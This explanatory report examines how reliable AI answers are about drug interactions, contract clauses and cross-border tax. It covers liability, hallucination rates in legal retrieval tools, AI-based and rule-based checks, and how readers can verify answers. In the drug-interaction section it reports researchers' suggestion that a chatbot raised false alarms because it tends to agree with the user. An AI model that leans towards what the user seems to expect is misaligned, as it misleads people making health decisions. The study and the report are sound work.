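Reliance on a chatbot fits this test poorly. A chatbot has no professional licence to show that it is competent. Users often leave out facts that they do not know are relevant, and those facts may never come up in the conversation. NerdWallet's testers left out such facts on purpose. Good faith is easier to show, though a notice that answers can be wrong makes it harder. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent body within the IRS, considers reliance on AI advice unlikely to be reasonable unless a tax professional has checked it. This guidance does not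 bind a court, but it indicates what a taxpayer should expect.

Suppose two Americans each underpay their tax on foreign income by $20,000. One gave all her records to a qualified accountant, who made the mistake. She owes the tax and interest, but has a good argument against the $4,000 penalty and may be able to recover some of her loss from the accountant. The other, who followed a chatbot, will probably owe the tax, the penalty and interest, and has no adviser to claim against.

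Under the UK test of "reasonable excuse", the taxpayer must have behaved as a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. Harber cited her mental health and her ignorance of the law, but the tribunal found neither sufficient. Relying on another person can excuse a failure to notify HMRC only if the taxpayer also took reasonable care to avoid the failure. A single question to a chatbot is much weaker evidence of such care than a detailed exchange with an accountant. Harber's case does not settle this point, because AI supplied her arguments in the appeal, not the advice that led her to miss the deadline.

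Even advice from a tax authority may give little protection. In August 2025, the California agency that collects sales tax introduced an AI tool to help its staff answer questions. Hollingsworth (2025), in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*, reports that the agency excuses people from tax, interest and penalties that result from its wrong written advice, but not from wrong advice given by telephone. Staff check the tool's answers and pass them on only by voice, so a shop owner who follows a wrong answer would have to pay any resulting tax, interest and penalties.

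### Penalties for foreign accounts and companies

Cross-border mistakes can be expensive even when no tax is due. Americans whose foreign accounts together exceed $10,000 at any time in a year must report them to the US Treasury. The basic maximum penalty is $10,000 for each report that someone unintentionally fails to file. For a wilful failure, it is the greater of $100,000 or half the account balance. The current dollar limits are higher because the government adjusts them for inflation.

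Owners of foreign companies often have to file a separate IRS form for each one. Missing it can cost $10,000 a year for each company, plus up to $50,000 if the owner still does not file after the IRS sends a notice. In the UK, penalties for errors about offshore income can reach 200% of the tax.

An American in London who owns a small British company might ask a chatbot whether she owes US tax on her earnings. It answers that she owes nothing because her UK tax cancels the US tax, which may be true. But if it doesn't mention that she must also report her foreign accounts and her company to the US government, and she files neither report for three years, the basic penalties could reach $60,000 ($10,000 for each of three account reports and three company forms). That figure is her exposure rather than a likely bill, because she might avoid the penalties by showing reasonable cause or by using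 an IRS scheme for people who come forward voluntarily.

A case that did not involve AI shows how large tax penalties can become. Alexandru Bittner, a businessman with Romanian and US citizenship, did not know that he had to report his accounts while living in Romania. The IRS charged him $2.72 million for five years of late reports, at $10,000 per account per year. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled that the $10,000 limit applied to each report, regardless of how many accounts it covered, which cut the maximum penalty to $50,000.

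### Why the cases give no rate of harm

Counting these cases can't show how often AI advice causes harm, because a case becomes public only if someone notices the error, connects it with AI and then sues, publishes or speaks to a reporter. A patient who faints after combining two medicines may blame the illness, and a taxpayer whose mistake the authorities miss never appears in the records.

The count also includes allegations that may turn out to be false and invented citations that did not affect the person who filed them. The number of people at risk is just as uncertain. Many people ask ChatGPT about their health, but most do not ask about drug combinations, and many do not act on the answer.

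Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those, roughly 160 people, had changed their medicines because of it. Some of the changes may have been harmless or even beneficial, so the figure does not measure how many people were injured.

In one study, experts assessed a set of answers about common medicines from a 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and judged that more than a fifth could lead to severe harm or death. The researchers had picked out risky answers for the experts to assess, so the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the average answer is, and weaker evidence of how many patients would follow a dangerous one.

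### User, professional or AI company?

The loss falls first on the user in most cases, but the chance of passing it on differs between the fields.

| Field | Who bears the loss first | Who else might have to pay | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The patient or family | The doctor, if one was involved; otherwise perhaps the AI company | One court allowed a claim that treated a chatbot as a product; the suits over drug advice are undecided |
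| Contracts | The party that relied on the answer, or the other party if a dispute follows | A business whose own chatbot misstated its terms; a careless lawyer; perhaps the AI company | Air Canada had to pay; the claim against OpenAI is undecided |
| Tax | The taxpayer | A careless adviser | Taxpayers remained liable in Harber and Clinco |

A user who involves a professional has someone to claim against. Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients a duty of care, usually carry insurance and can lose the right to practise. US tax advisers who misuse AI could face censure, suspension or disbarment from practice before the IRS, according to Journal of Accountancy. But a professional's mistake can hurt the client first, as it did the defendant in the New York business dispute.

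AI companies face the most serious claims over medicines, because patients may act on a chatbot's answer without consulting a doctor and because product liability law developed largely to compensate people for physical injury. In many US states, that law does not cover purely financial losses. A person with an unexpected tax bill or an unfavourable contract would usually need another basis for a claim, such as a careless misstatement or a broken promise. Nippon Life faces the same obstacle when it argues that OpenAI is liable for ChatGPT as a product, because most of the loss it wants to recover is legal fees.

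## Do web search, supplied documents and automatic checks remove the errors?

Web search, supplied documents and automatic checks reduce the errors in AI answers but do not remove them, and a web search can introduce new ones. An August 2026 study tested eight AI systems that could look up the law. The best one, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers about Luxembourg's civil code and in 20% of those about EU data protection law. In the main experiment with contracts, AI checks worked better on invented clauses than on misread ones. Ordinary software can compare an answer with a database or a contract more reliably than AI can, but it detects only the errors that the comparison covers.

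### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval starts with a search program that picks a few passages from a collection, such as the web, a legal database or an uploaded contract. Some programs look for passages that share words with the question. Others turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and choose the closest matches. The software then adds the chosen passages to the question, and the model writes an answer from both.

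Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare answering from retrieved passages to taking an open-book test. The model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, but nothing forces it to follow the passages. Their study of legal research tools gives clear examples of what can go wrong.

The search may find the wrong document. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule for defendants who misunderstood the facts, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. When they asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it cited a real decision by someone else, in which one of the parties shared the invented judge's first name.

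Even when the search finds the right document, the model may misread it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the online world Second Life, but the passage it cited described a promise by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

An answer can also cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a US Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court decided. Magesh and colleagues call this fault misgrounding, and it can occur even when the claim is correct. Checking only that the source exists would not reveal the error, as in Bodrul Zzaman's tax appeal.

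A source can also support a claim and still be the wrong source to use. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source applies to the place, date and legal point in question. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented a rule on searching cars as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it.

### Tests of legal research tools

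Before 2024, companies selling AI legal research tools had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations or providing "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 questions between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, without a database, hallucinated more often than all three.

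Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate is misleadingly low because the tool gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Of its complete answers, about 45% contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after the search had found relevant material.

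These figures are out of date, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. The rates also never represented everyday use, because the researchers chose difficult questions.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) later tested different features from the same companies, also with poor results. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states, with answers taken from tables compiled by government lawyers. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the tables and Lexis+ AI only 29%, but half of the Westlaw tool's "yes" answers were wrong. Westlaw's tool accepted no more than 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out most of the background they gave the other systems.

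Their own research tool, STARA, scored 83%. Much of the difference may come from the way STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and the surrounding provisions to each passage before a model reads it. In a software contract, the same method would present the liability cap with the definition of "Fees" and the exception in clause 11.4.

When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, they found that 135 were real laws that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the tables raised STARA's score to 92%. They did not recalculate the commercial tools' scores, so the 92% is not comparable with the 58% and 64%. The correction would probably have helped Westlaw little, because only 5 of the 47 apparent false alarms they checked from its tool were correct.

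*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports the newest results. It tested eight systems, pairing each of two search programs with each of four models, on 317 questions that experts had checked.

| Model and search method | Data protection law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search by words | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, search by meaning | 36.2% | 22.0% |
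| GPT-4, search by words | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4, search by meaning | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search by words | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search by meaning | 48.3% | 32.1% |

*Share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, from Das and colleagues. Two systems using Mixtral 8x7B fell between these extremes.*

Changing the search program nearly doubled GPT-5's rate on data protection law but cut GPT-4's by a third. A company that upgrades the model behind its tool can't assume the old search program will suit the new one.

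Long answers also give a model more chances to make errors. GPT-5's answers on data protection law averaged 18 claims when it used keyword search, and only 1.5% of the claims in a typical answer lacked support. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers that long would contain at least one, close to the 20% that the researchers found.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Das and colleagues also calculated separate rates for claims that contradicted the evidence, but some of these rates are hard to interpret because they are higher than the broader rates that should include them.

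They found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions that lawyers wrote for the study, although the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had usually handled such questions well. PhantomBench found the same weakness in models without search. A user who asks about a clause or treaty article that does not exist therefore cannot count on retrieval to expose the mistake.

Retrieval helps when it supplies the right text. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Japanese bar exam essays. When the model o3 worked from memory without examples, it got 35% of its references to laws and precedents wrong. Adding the text of the law lowered the error rate of every model tested. The models were given the right law and didn't have to search for it, so the result is closer to uploading a contract than to searching the web.

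Errors from professional tools have also reached the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. A public list of court matters in which AI hallucinations came up has 2,203 entries, and more than half of these (1,264) date from 2026.

### Web search and drug interactions

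Web search helped GPT-4o find real drug interactions but also made it report interactions where there were none. For *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues gave the model 83 lists of three to six medicines in the summer of 2025. Each list contained one interaction or none, according to Lexicomp. The model had to name the interacting pair or answer "No interaction". They ran each list five times without web access and five times with a single search.

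| Interaction in the list | Number of lists | Right all five times, no search | Right all five times, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade C (monitor) | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| Grade D (consider a change) | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| Grade X (avoid) | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| None | 24 | 15 | 2 |

*Results for GPT-4o, from Henry and colleagues.*

Average accuracy rose from 54.7% to 69.2%, but median accuracy on the lists with no interaction fell from 100% to 40%. For a typical list of this kind, the model wrongly reported an interaction in three of five attempts.

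Whether search helps overall depends on how many lists contain an interaction. In this test, 71% did. Search raised the share of those lists that the model got right every time from 31% to 73%, but lowered it for harmless lists from 63% to 8%. At those rates, search improves the total only if more than about 56% of lists contain an interaction. The percentage of lists with an interaction may well be lower for patients who take a few common medicines.

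Henry and colleagues suggest that the false alarms arose because the model tends to agree with the user, and asking about an interaction hints that there is one. The search results may also have been one-sided, because warnings about interactions are more common online than confirmations that a combination is safe. The study did not test either explanation. It used a separate version of GPT-4o for the searches, so searching may not account for the whole difference. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded the study.

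Curated documents may be a better source than the open web. *DART* (2025) found that summaries of official Italian drug documents improved interaction detection, even in small models. But the benefit is not guaranteed. A revised version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) compared prescription advice from four models with and without retrieval. Reviewers rated only GPT-5.6 Luna higher on all five measures with retrieval than without it. The ratings covered just 12 patient profiles, and one of the two reviewers was a pharmacy student.

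### Drug-reference assistants

Some medical publishers sell assistants that answer only from the publishers' own collections. Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI, for example, draws on the company's journals and textbooks. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared it with Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp) on 280 drug pairs. The comparison dates from May 2026 or earlier.

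| | ClinicalKey AI | Lexidrug |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
| Change the treatment | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
| Evidence rated "high" | 85% | 23.5% |
| Suggested an alternative medicine | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

Lexidrug and ClinicalKey AI usually agreed on how the medicines interact. The paper reports agreement above 99%, but its counts imply that the tools differed on at least eight pairs, which would put agreement at 97% at most. They disagreed much more about what to do. Several cancer medicines, including erlotinib, work less well when a patient also takes a drug that reduces stomach acid. Lexidrug often treated this as manageable, while ClinicalKey AI tended to advise against the combination. A patient who followed the stricter advice might give up effective heartburn treatment or switch to a weaker cancer medicine.

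The evidence ratings are a more serious concern. The researchers suspect that ClinicalKey AI rates an article in a respected journal as strong evidence even if it describes only a few patients. A doctor who sees "avoid" and "high evidence" together has little reason to look further.

ClinicalKey AI also filled in details that Lexidrug's editors had left blank, such as how soon an interaction begins. A blank can mean nobody knows, so a more complete answer is not necessarily better. The study counted the suggested alternatives but did not check whether they were safe. Nearly all the drug pairs do interact, so the study also could not measure how often the assistant warns about a harmless pair.

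The preprint lists no funder. It cites an earlier evaluation by Livingston and colleagues that reported 95.5% accuracy and potential harm in 0.47% of answers. Elsevier employees ran that evaluation, so the independent comparison deserves more weight despite its narrower scope.

### Using AI to check AI

Developers can also have a model check an answer before the user sees it. Yadav and Gurugubelli tried an elaborate version of this on 120 of the contracts in LegalHalluLens. They took clauses that Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google, had extracted from each contract and gave the same model six roles in a debate about them:

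- The Skeptic questions the extraction. For a liability cap, it asks whether the figure appears in the contract or is merely a common one.
- The Supporter defends the extraction using only exact quotations.
- The Re-extractor goes back to the contract once if the first attempt picked the wrong clause.
- The Arbiter settles any disagreement that remains after two rounds.
- The Verifier searches the contract independently.
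- The Judge reads the whole debate and decides.

The Judge could add a clause only if the Verifier had found it and the debate had ended in agreement, and it could not delete a clause that the Verifier had confirmed was present.

The debate cut the number of reported clauses that were not in the contract from 524 to 287, a 45% drop. The number of real clauses reported with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. Under the study's strict marking, about half of the clauses that the model correctly found were still reported with wrong content. In the software contract, the debate might therefore remove a cap that does not exist but still omit the confidentiality exception from a real cap.

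Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute this to assumptions shared by all six roles, which used the same model. A Skeptic that misinterprets an exception is likely to accept the same error in the extraction. An invented clause is easier to catch because there is no passage to quote.

The experiment was a single run with one model, and another AI model marked the results. It did not compare the debate with a simpler one, so it does not show whether the carefully designed roles were necessary. Using models from different companies might help, but they can share errors too. Three of the chatbots The Finance Buff tested gave the same wrong tax bill.

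A checker that can search has more evidence to use. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test set of 1,300 entries by planting errors in excerpts from US legal briefs and adding some AI-written case summaries. GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the faulty citations, but its overall score of 55% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right. Some of the warnings scored as wrong may reflect the limits of the databases it could search, and a few exposed real mistakes in briefs written before chatbots existed.

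GPT-5 reliably detected citations to cases that did not exist. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of claims that misrepresented a case, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack page numbers. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. Where errors are rarer, an even larger share of the warnings would be false.

### Checks that do not rely on a model's judgement

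Ordinary software can look up a fact or compare two pieces of text by fixed rules. It does not rely on a model's assumptions, and it gives the same result each time.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every pair of medicines in an interaction checker | A recorded interaction that the answer omits; a severity that the database does not support | A medicine the user did not mention; an interaction nobody has recorded |
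| Search the contract for the quoted words | Invented or altered wording; a clause number that does not exist | An exception elsewhere; a relevant clause that the answer never mentions; a clause that local law makes void |
| Look up the treaty article and its dates | An invented article; a treaty that has ended; an old rate | Wrong facts about the taxpayer; a condition that the taxpayer does not meet |

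To check medicines, the software must turn the user's words into the database's drug names. For a patient who takes verapamil and Paxlovid, it must look up both of Paxlovid's ingredients. If it finds the interaction between verapamil and one of those ingredients, ritonavir, it can show the database's warning even if the model wrote that there was no interaction.

A lookup can fail at the first step, when the system matches a user's words to database entries. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that advises pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. Its database lists "severe malabsorption disorder" as a reason to avoid some pills, but a customer is more likely to mention coeliac disease. When a word such as "starch" matched several entries, an early version sometimes just took the first one.

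Sabel and colleagues added software that finds similar terms and has the chatbot ask the customer which one applies. They also used one model to interpret the customer's words and another to choose suitable pills. They have not measured how well the system performs.

If the software misidentifies the ingredient in one of ten medicines, nine of the 45 checks between pairs become unreliable, because the database would return correct entries for the wrong drug. Showing users the ingredients that the software looked up would give them a chance to notice the mistake.

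A quotation check is simpler. The software searches the contract for the words the model put in quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. It would reject an invented quotation from clause 14.3 of a contract that ends at clause 12, or one that changes 30 days to 60. It may also reject a genuine quotation if the contract was scanned and some letters were misread.

Suppose the model quotes the supplier's promise that its liability "will not exceed the Fees" but omits the rest of the sentence, "except as set out in clause 11.4". The quotation passes an automatic check because every word is in the contract. Software can prevent this error by showing the whole sentence and every clause it refers to. It would still miss an exception that the sentence does not mention, such as a later clause stating that nothing in the agreement limits liability for data breaches. Searching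 the contract for "liability" would find that clause, but someone would still have to decide which results matter.

A useful tax lookup needs dates as well as the text of the treaty. A table for the US–Hungary treaty could record that the 15% limit on dividend tax applied to payments before 1 January 2024. The software would then accept an answer of 15% for a dividend paid in June 2023 and reject it for one paid in June 2024. Other taxes would need a separate rule, because the same date applies to the start of the tax period rather than to the payment.

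Having the official text may not be enough to prevent errors. Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to claims for periods beginning before October 2000. STARA quoted the formula accurately, including the date limit, but reported it as the method the state uses now.

A treaty lookup also depends on facts about the taxpayer. The UK–US treaty sets a zero rate for some dividends, so an answer of 0% would pass a check that the rate exists. To reject that answer for the UK company that bought its US subsidiary nine months earlier, the software would need the purchase date and a rule that counts the months. Such rules are much harder to write for residence and for the conditions meant to stop misuse of the treaty. It is unknown how well such a lookup would work on real treaty questions.

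The software's handling of a failed check also matters. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases marked as overruled but left the sentences that relied on them. If so, the check removed the one clue that would have helped a reader find the error.

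## What should be checked before acting on an answer in each field?

Readers should check an AI answer about a medicine against an interaction checker and the official label, one about a contract against the signed document, and one about cross-border tax against the treaty and both countries' laws. These checks expose inventions more easily than omissions, so readers should also look for what the answer left out. If a mistake could injure someone or cost a lot of money, a qualified person should check the answer too. But experts can also miss AI errors. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when they saw a wrong suggestion they believed came from AI.

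### Before starting, stopping or combining medicines

Suppose a man of 70 takes apixaban to prevent a stroke and asks a chatbot whether he can take diclofenac for a painful knee. The chatbot answers that a short course is safe. Diclofenac, a relative of ibuprofen, can damage the stomach lining, and apixaban makes any bleeding harder to stop. He can test the answer in six steps:

1. List every medicine, supplement, herbal product and recreational drug, including alcohol, and every illness. The chatbot cannot warn about a product that nobody mentioned.
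2. Copy the active ingredients from the packets. This catches a brand name that the chatbot matched to the wrong drug, and two products that contain the same drug.
3. Enter the whole list in an interaction checker, and preferably in a second one, to find real interactions that the chatbot missed.
4. Read the official label or the leaflet in the packet. It covers illnesses, food and dose, and sometimes an interaction that the checkers lack.
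5. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before starting, stopping or combining anything. They can spot advice that suits most people but not this patient, and false alarms that might lead him to give up a medicine he needs.
6. Treat new symptoms as urgent, in case an error got past the other steps.

Patients often leave herbal medicines off the list of what they take. Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, interviewed 658 people with long-term illnesses at two Vietnamese hospitals. Of the 320 who used herbal medicines, 307 (96%) had not told the professionals treating them. More than half of those 307 thought herbal products were safe because they were natural, and about a third said nobody had asked. At least one database listed a possible interaction for 100 of the 320, though few of the warnings were for major interactions.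 Green tea came up most often, so the list should include anything a person drinks or eats regularly for their health.

Hep's *Drug Interactions*, a guide for people with liver disease, lists illicit drugs among the things to discuss with a doctor and pharmacist. Merck Manuals' *How to Reduce the Risk of Drug-Drug Interactions* also recommends keeping a list of illnesses and using one pharmacy that holds a complete record. A pharmacist who sees only the diclofenac has no reason to check for an interaction with apixaban.

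The drug's label includes information that a check of drug pairs leaves out. *Drug Interactions*, a guide from the US medicines regulator (FDA), gives the example of a nasal decongestant that can cause an unwanted reaction in someone with high blood pressure, even if they take no other medicine. The FDA recommends reading the label every time, because manufacturers change it as new information emerges.

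Poison Help, the US national poison advice service, says that anyone who has difficulty breathing, collapses or has a seizure needs an immediate 911 call. It also warns that serious poisoning does not always show early signs, so someone who realises they have taken a dangerous combination should call the service (1-800-222-1222) even if they feel well. For the man on apixaban, black stools or vomiting blood would be an emergency, and he should not delay getting help to ask the chatbot again whether the combination is safe.

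### Why one interaction checker is not enough

Interaction checkers often disagree about which medicines interact. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) entered 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates into three checkers. All the patients took a medicine against blood clots, and they averaged about nine medicines each. Together, the checkers listed 1,143 interacting pairs, of which 799 (70%) appeared in only one checker and 107 (9%) in all three.

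Other comparisons found similar disagreement.

| Study | Medicines compared | Checkers | Share of listed interactions that every checker included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareef and colleagues, 2023 prescriptions | Prescriptions that included an anti-clotting medicine | 3 | 9% |
| Carollo and colleagues, July 2023 | Five heartburn medicines | 5 | 4.5–6% |
| Xu and colleagues, July–August 2025 | Six antidepressants | 5 | 12–20% |
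| Phan and colleagues, 2024–25 interviews | Herbal products | 4 | Under 1% |

Interaction checkers also differ in their severity ratings. Shareef and colleagues found that Micromedex rated apixaban with diclofenac as a major interaction, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. In *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025), three checkers rated the antidepressant fluvoxamine with clarithromycin as severe, one as moderate and one as minor.

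These figures exaggerate the danger, because many of the disputed interactions are trivial. The checkers also use their severity scales differently. Micromedex rated more than 90% of the antidepressant interactions it listed as severe, while the other four rated most of theirs as moderate or minor. Even so, a missing entry is weak evidence of safety. *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* points out that DrugBank, a free database, carries a warning that "No interactions found" does not prove that two drugs are safe together.

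A second checker lists many of the drug pairs that the first one misses. In the study by Shareef and colleagues, Drugs.com listed 52% of the pairs that any checker listed. Adding Lexicomp raises that to 88%, leaving out only the 133 pairs that Micromedex alone listed. Using two checkers also produces a longer list of warnings, many of which will not matter, and a pharmacist may have to sort them.

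A drug's official label can list interactions that interaction checkers miss. *Agreement of Different Drug-Drug Interaction Checkers for Proton Pump Inhibitors* (Carollo, Crisafulli and colleagues, 2024) compared five checkers with the European and US labels of common heartburn medicines. All five checkers missed five drugs that the labels list as interacting with pantoprazole, including the HIV medicine darunavir. But the labels named far fewer drugs than the checkers did, so a label cannot replace a checker.

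Chatbots sometimes flag interactions that free checkers miss. Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots and two free checkers on 150 pairs of heart and diabetes medicines, using Lexicomp as the reference. Lexicomp rated about 100 pairs as moderate or major interactions. Drugs.com missed 16 of these and DrugBank missed 30, while the free version of ChatGPT, tested in early 2025 or before, missed only two. However, ChatGPT also raised false alarms on 43 of the other 48 pairs, and Gemini reported an interaction for all 150. A chatbot's warning is therefore worth checking further, even if the first checker shows nothing, but it does not justify stopping a medicine.

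### Before relying on a contract clause

Suppose a business rents an office in Manchester for ten years at £40,000 a year. Its owner asks a chatbot whether she can leave early, and it replies that she can end the lease after five years by giving six months' notice.

She should first open the signed lease and read the whole clause. If the clause isn't there, the chatbot made it up. It is there, but it lets her leave only if she "has paid the Rent" by the date the lease would end. The chatbot gave the right date and notice period but left out this condition.

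Next she should look up the defined terms, follow the cross-references and search the rest of the document for exceptions, which are often introduced by words such as "except", "subject to" and "notwithstanding". She finds that "Rent" includes the service charge, of which she has withheld £300 in a dispute. English courts apply such conditions strictly, so the unpaid £300 could keep her in the lease for another five years, at a cost of £200,000. Under another clause, notice by email is not valid. She should check later amendments and side letters in the same way, because they can change a clause without altering the original document.

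The owner also needs to check for missing terms, which neither the chatbot's summary nor the clause will show. The best way is to list what she expects the lease to contain before she rereads the answer. For example, she pays rent three months in advance, and the lease would end one month into a quarter, so she might expect a refund of the other two months' rent, about £6,700. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that a tenant has no automatic right to such a refund, so she needs a clause that grants one. The lease may say "repay" instead of "refund", so she should search for several words before deciding that the clause is absent.

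She should then confirm which law governs the lease and whether that law overrides any of its terms. A chatbot might have given her an American rule about leaving early. Checking the law can also show that a clause is void even though the chatbot summarized it accurately, as with the German deadline for wage claims that does not exempt the minimum wage.

Whether a lawyer must read the contract depends on how much a mistake could cost and whether anyone could undo it. The possible loss can be much larger than the contract's price. The software contract with the missing confidentiality exception was worth $120,000 a year, but the exception was worth $1.88 million. Signing, giving notice, releasing claims and letting a deadline pass are all hard to reverse. The owner of the Manchester business should see a solicitor before she sends her notice, since she may not get another chance to leave.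 She would not need one for a £15 subscription that she can cancel every month.

Quotation-checking software can do part of the first step, but it cannot tell her that the £300 matters.

### Before relying on a tax treaty

A treaty answer needs more checks than a contract answer.

| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Write down the type of income, the payment date, and the recipient's residence, citizenship and shareholding | An answer based on facts that the chatbot assumed |
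| Find the treaty on a government website and confirm that it covers that tax in that year | An invented treaty, or one that has ended or not yet started |
| Look for later protocols and check whether the multilateral instrument changes the treaty | An old rate or condition |
| Read the whole article, then those on residence and on who qualifies for benefits | An invented article; a missed condition |
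| Look up the domestic law of both countries | A treaty limit mistaken for the tax due; a missed return, form or credit |
| Recalculate the tax | A wrong amount after a correct explanation |
| Get written advice from someone qualified in each country if the tax or penalty could be large | A mistake about which facts or rules matter |

The multilateral instrument changes a treaty only if both countries have joined it and both have put that treaty on their lists. Governments publish combined texts that are easier to read than the separate documents, but these are guides and do not replace the agreements. The reader should also check when the government last updated the combined text.

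An answer about cross-border tax should be checked against domestic law as well as the treaty, because a treaty usually limits a country's tax without creating one. Suppose a US citizen in Chicago receives a £10,000 dividend from an ordinary UK company. A chatbot finds the 15% limit in the UK–US treaty and tells her that the UK will withhold £1,500. The treaty does contain that limit, but UK law imposes no withholding tax on ordinary dividends, so the UK withholds nothing. If she claims a US credit for the £1,500 she never paid, she will underpay her US tax.

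A taxpayer with a cross-border question may need more than one adviser, since a British accountant may know little about US reporting rules. The advice should be in writing and state the facts it relies on, so that she can correct any that are wrong. Written advice may also help her contest a penalty.

Tax advisers also use AI, so a client can reasonably ask how they checked the output. Journal of Accountancy recommends that firms treat AI text as a draft, have a person verify every authority, fact, calculation and conclusion, and keep a record of the checks. The IRS office that oversees tax practitioners similarly leaves final decisions to qualified professionals in its June 2026 guidance, described in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

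### When is a professional check worth the money?

A simple rule for financial risks is to pay for a check when the chance of a costly error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the price of the check:

*p* × *L* > *C*

If an answer has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $1,000. A $400 review is worth buying if it would reliably catch the error.

People rarely know *p*, but they can work out how large it must be for a review to be worthwhile. Dividing the $400 fee by the $50,000 loss gives 0.8%, so the review is worthwhile unless the person is more than 99.2% sure that the answer contains no error of that kind. For the Manchester lease, dividing the £600 solicitor's fee by the £200,000 loss gives 0.3%. Few error rates in tests of AI on contracts or tax are low enough to justify that much confidence.

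The published error rates should not be used directly in the formula, however, because many errors cause no loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a summary of the software contract omits the confidentiality exception, and a 2% chance that the supplier leaks the customer's data. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2%. The expected loss is 0.2% of $1.88 million, or $3,760, which still justifies a $400 review.

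The loss should include interest, penalties and repeated mistakes, minus whatever the person could recover. For example, a UK company that loses $5,000 a year by planning on the wrong US dividend rate will lose $25,000 over five years. A 1.6% chance of error is then enough to justify a $400 fee, down from 8% for a single year's loss.

The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing $50,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000. A large company might see it that way, but a family could lose its home. People who could not absorb the loss should pay for a check even when it costs slightly more than the rule would justify.

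This calculation does not suit bodily harm. Unlike a financial loss, a damaged kidney or a death cannot be reversed with money, so there is no obvious figure for *L*. Governments do put a money value on small risks to life, for example when they decide which roads to improve, but they spread the cost and benefit over a whole population, while one patient bears the entire injury. A company deciding how much checking to buy for a health chatbot also keeps any savings while its users suffer the harm.

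The probability is just as hard to estimate. A high detection rate in a test of dental patients is poor evidence about one man with weak kidneys who takes nine medicines. But patients seldom need the formula, because asking a pharmacist is usually free and takes a few minutes.

### Do people notice the errors when they check?

People checking an AI answer can miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the computer did not flag. For example, a lawyer who reviews only the clauses in an AI summary could overlook a problem in a clause it left out, even if everything in the summary is correct.

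*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
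|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

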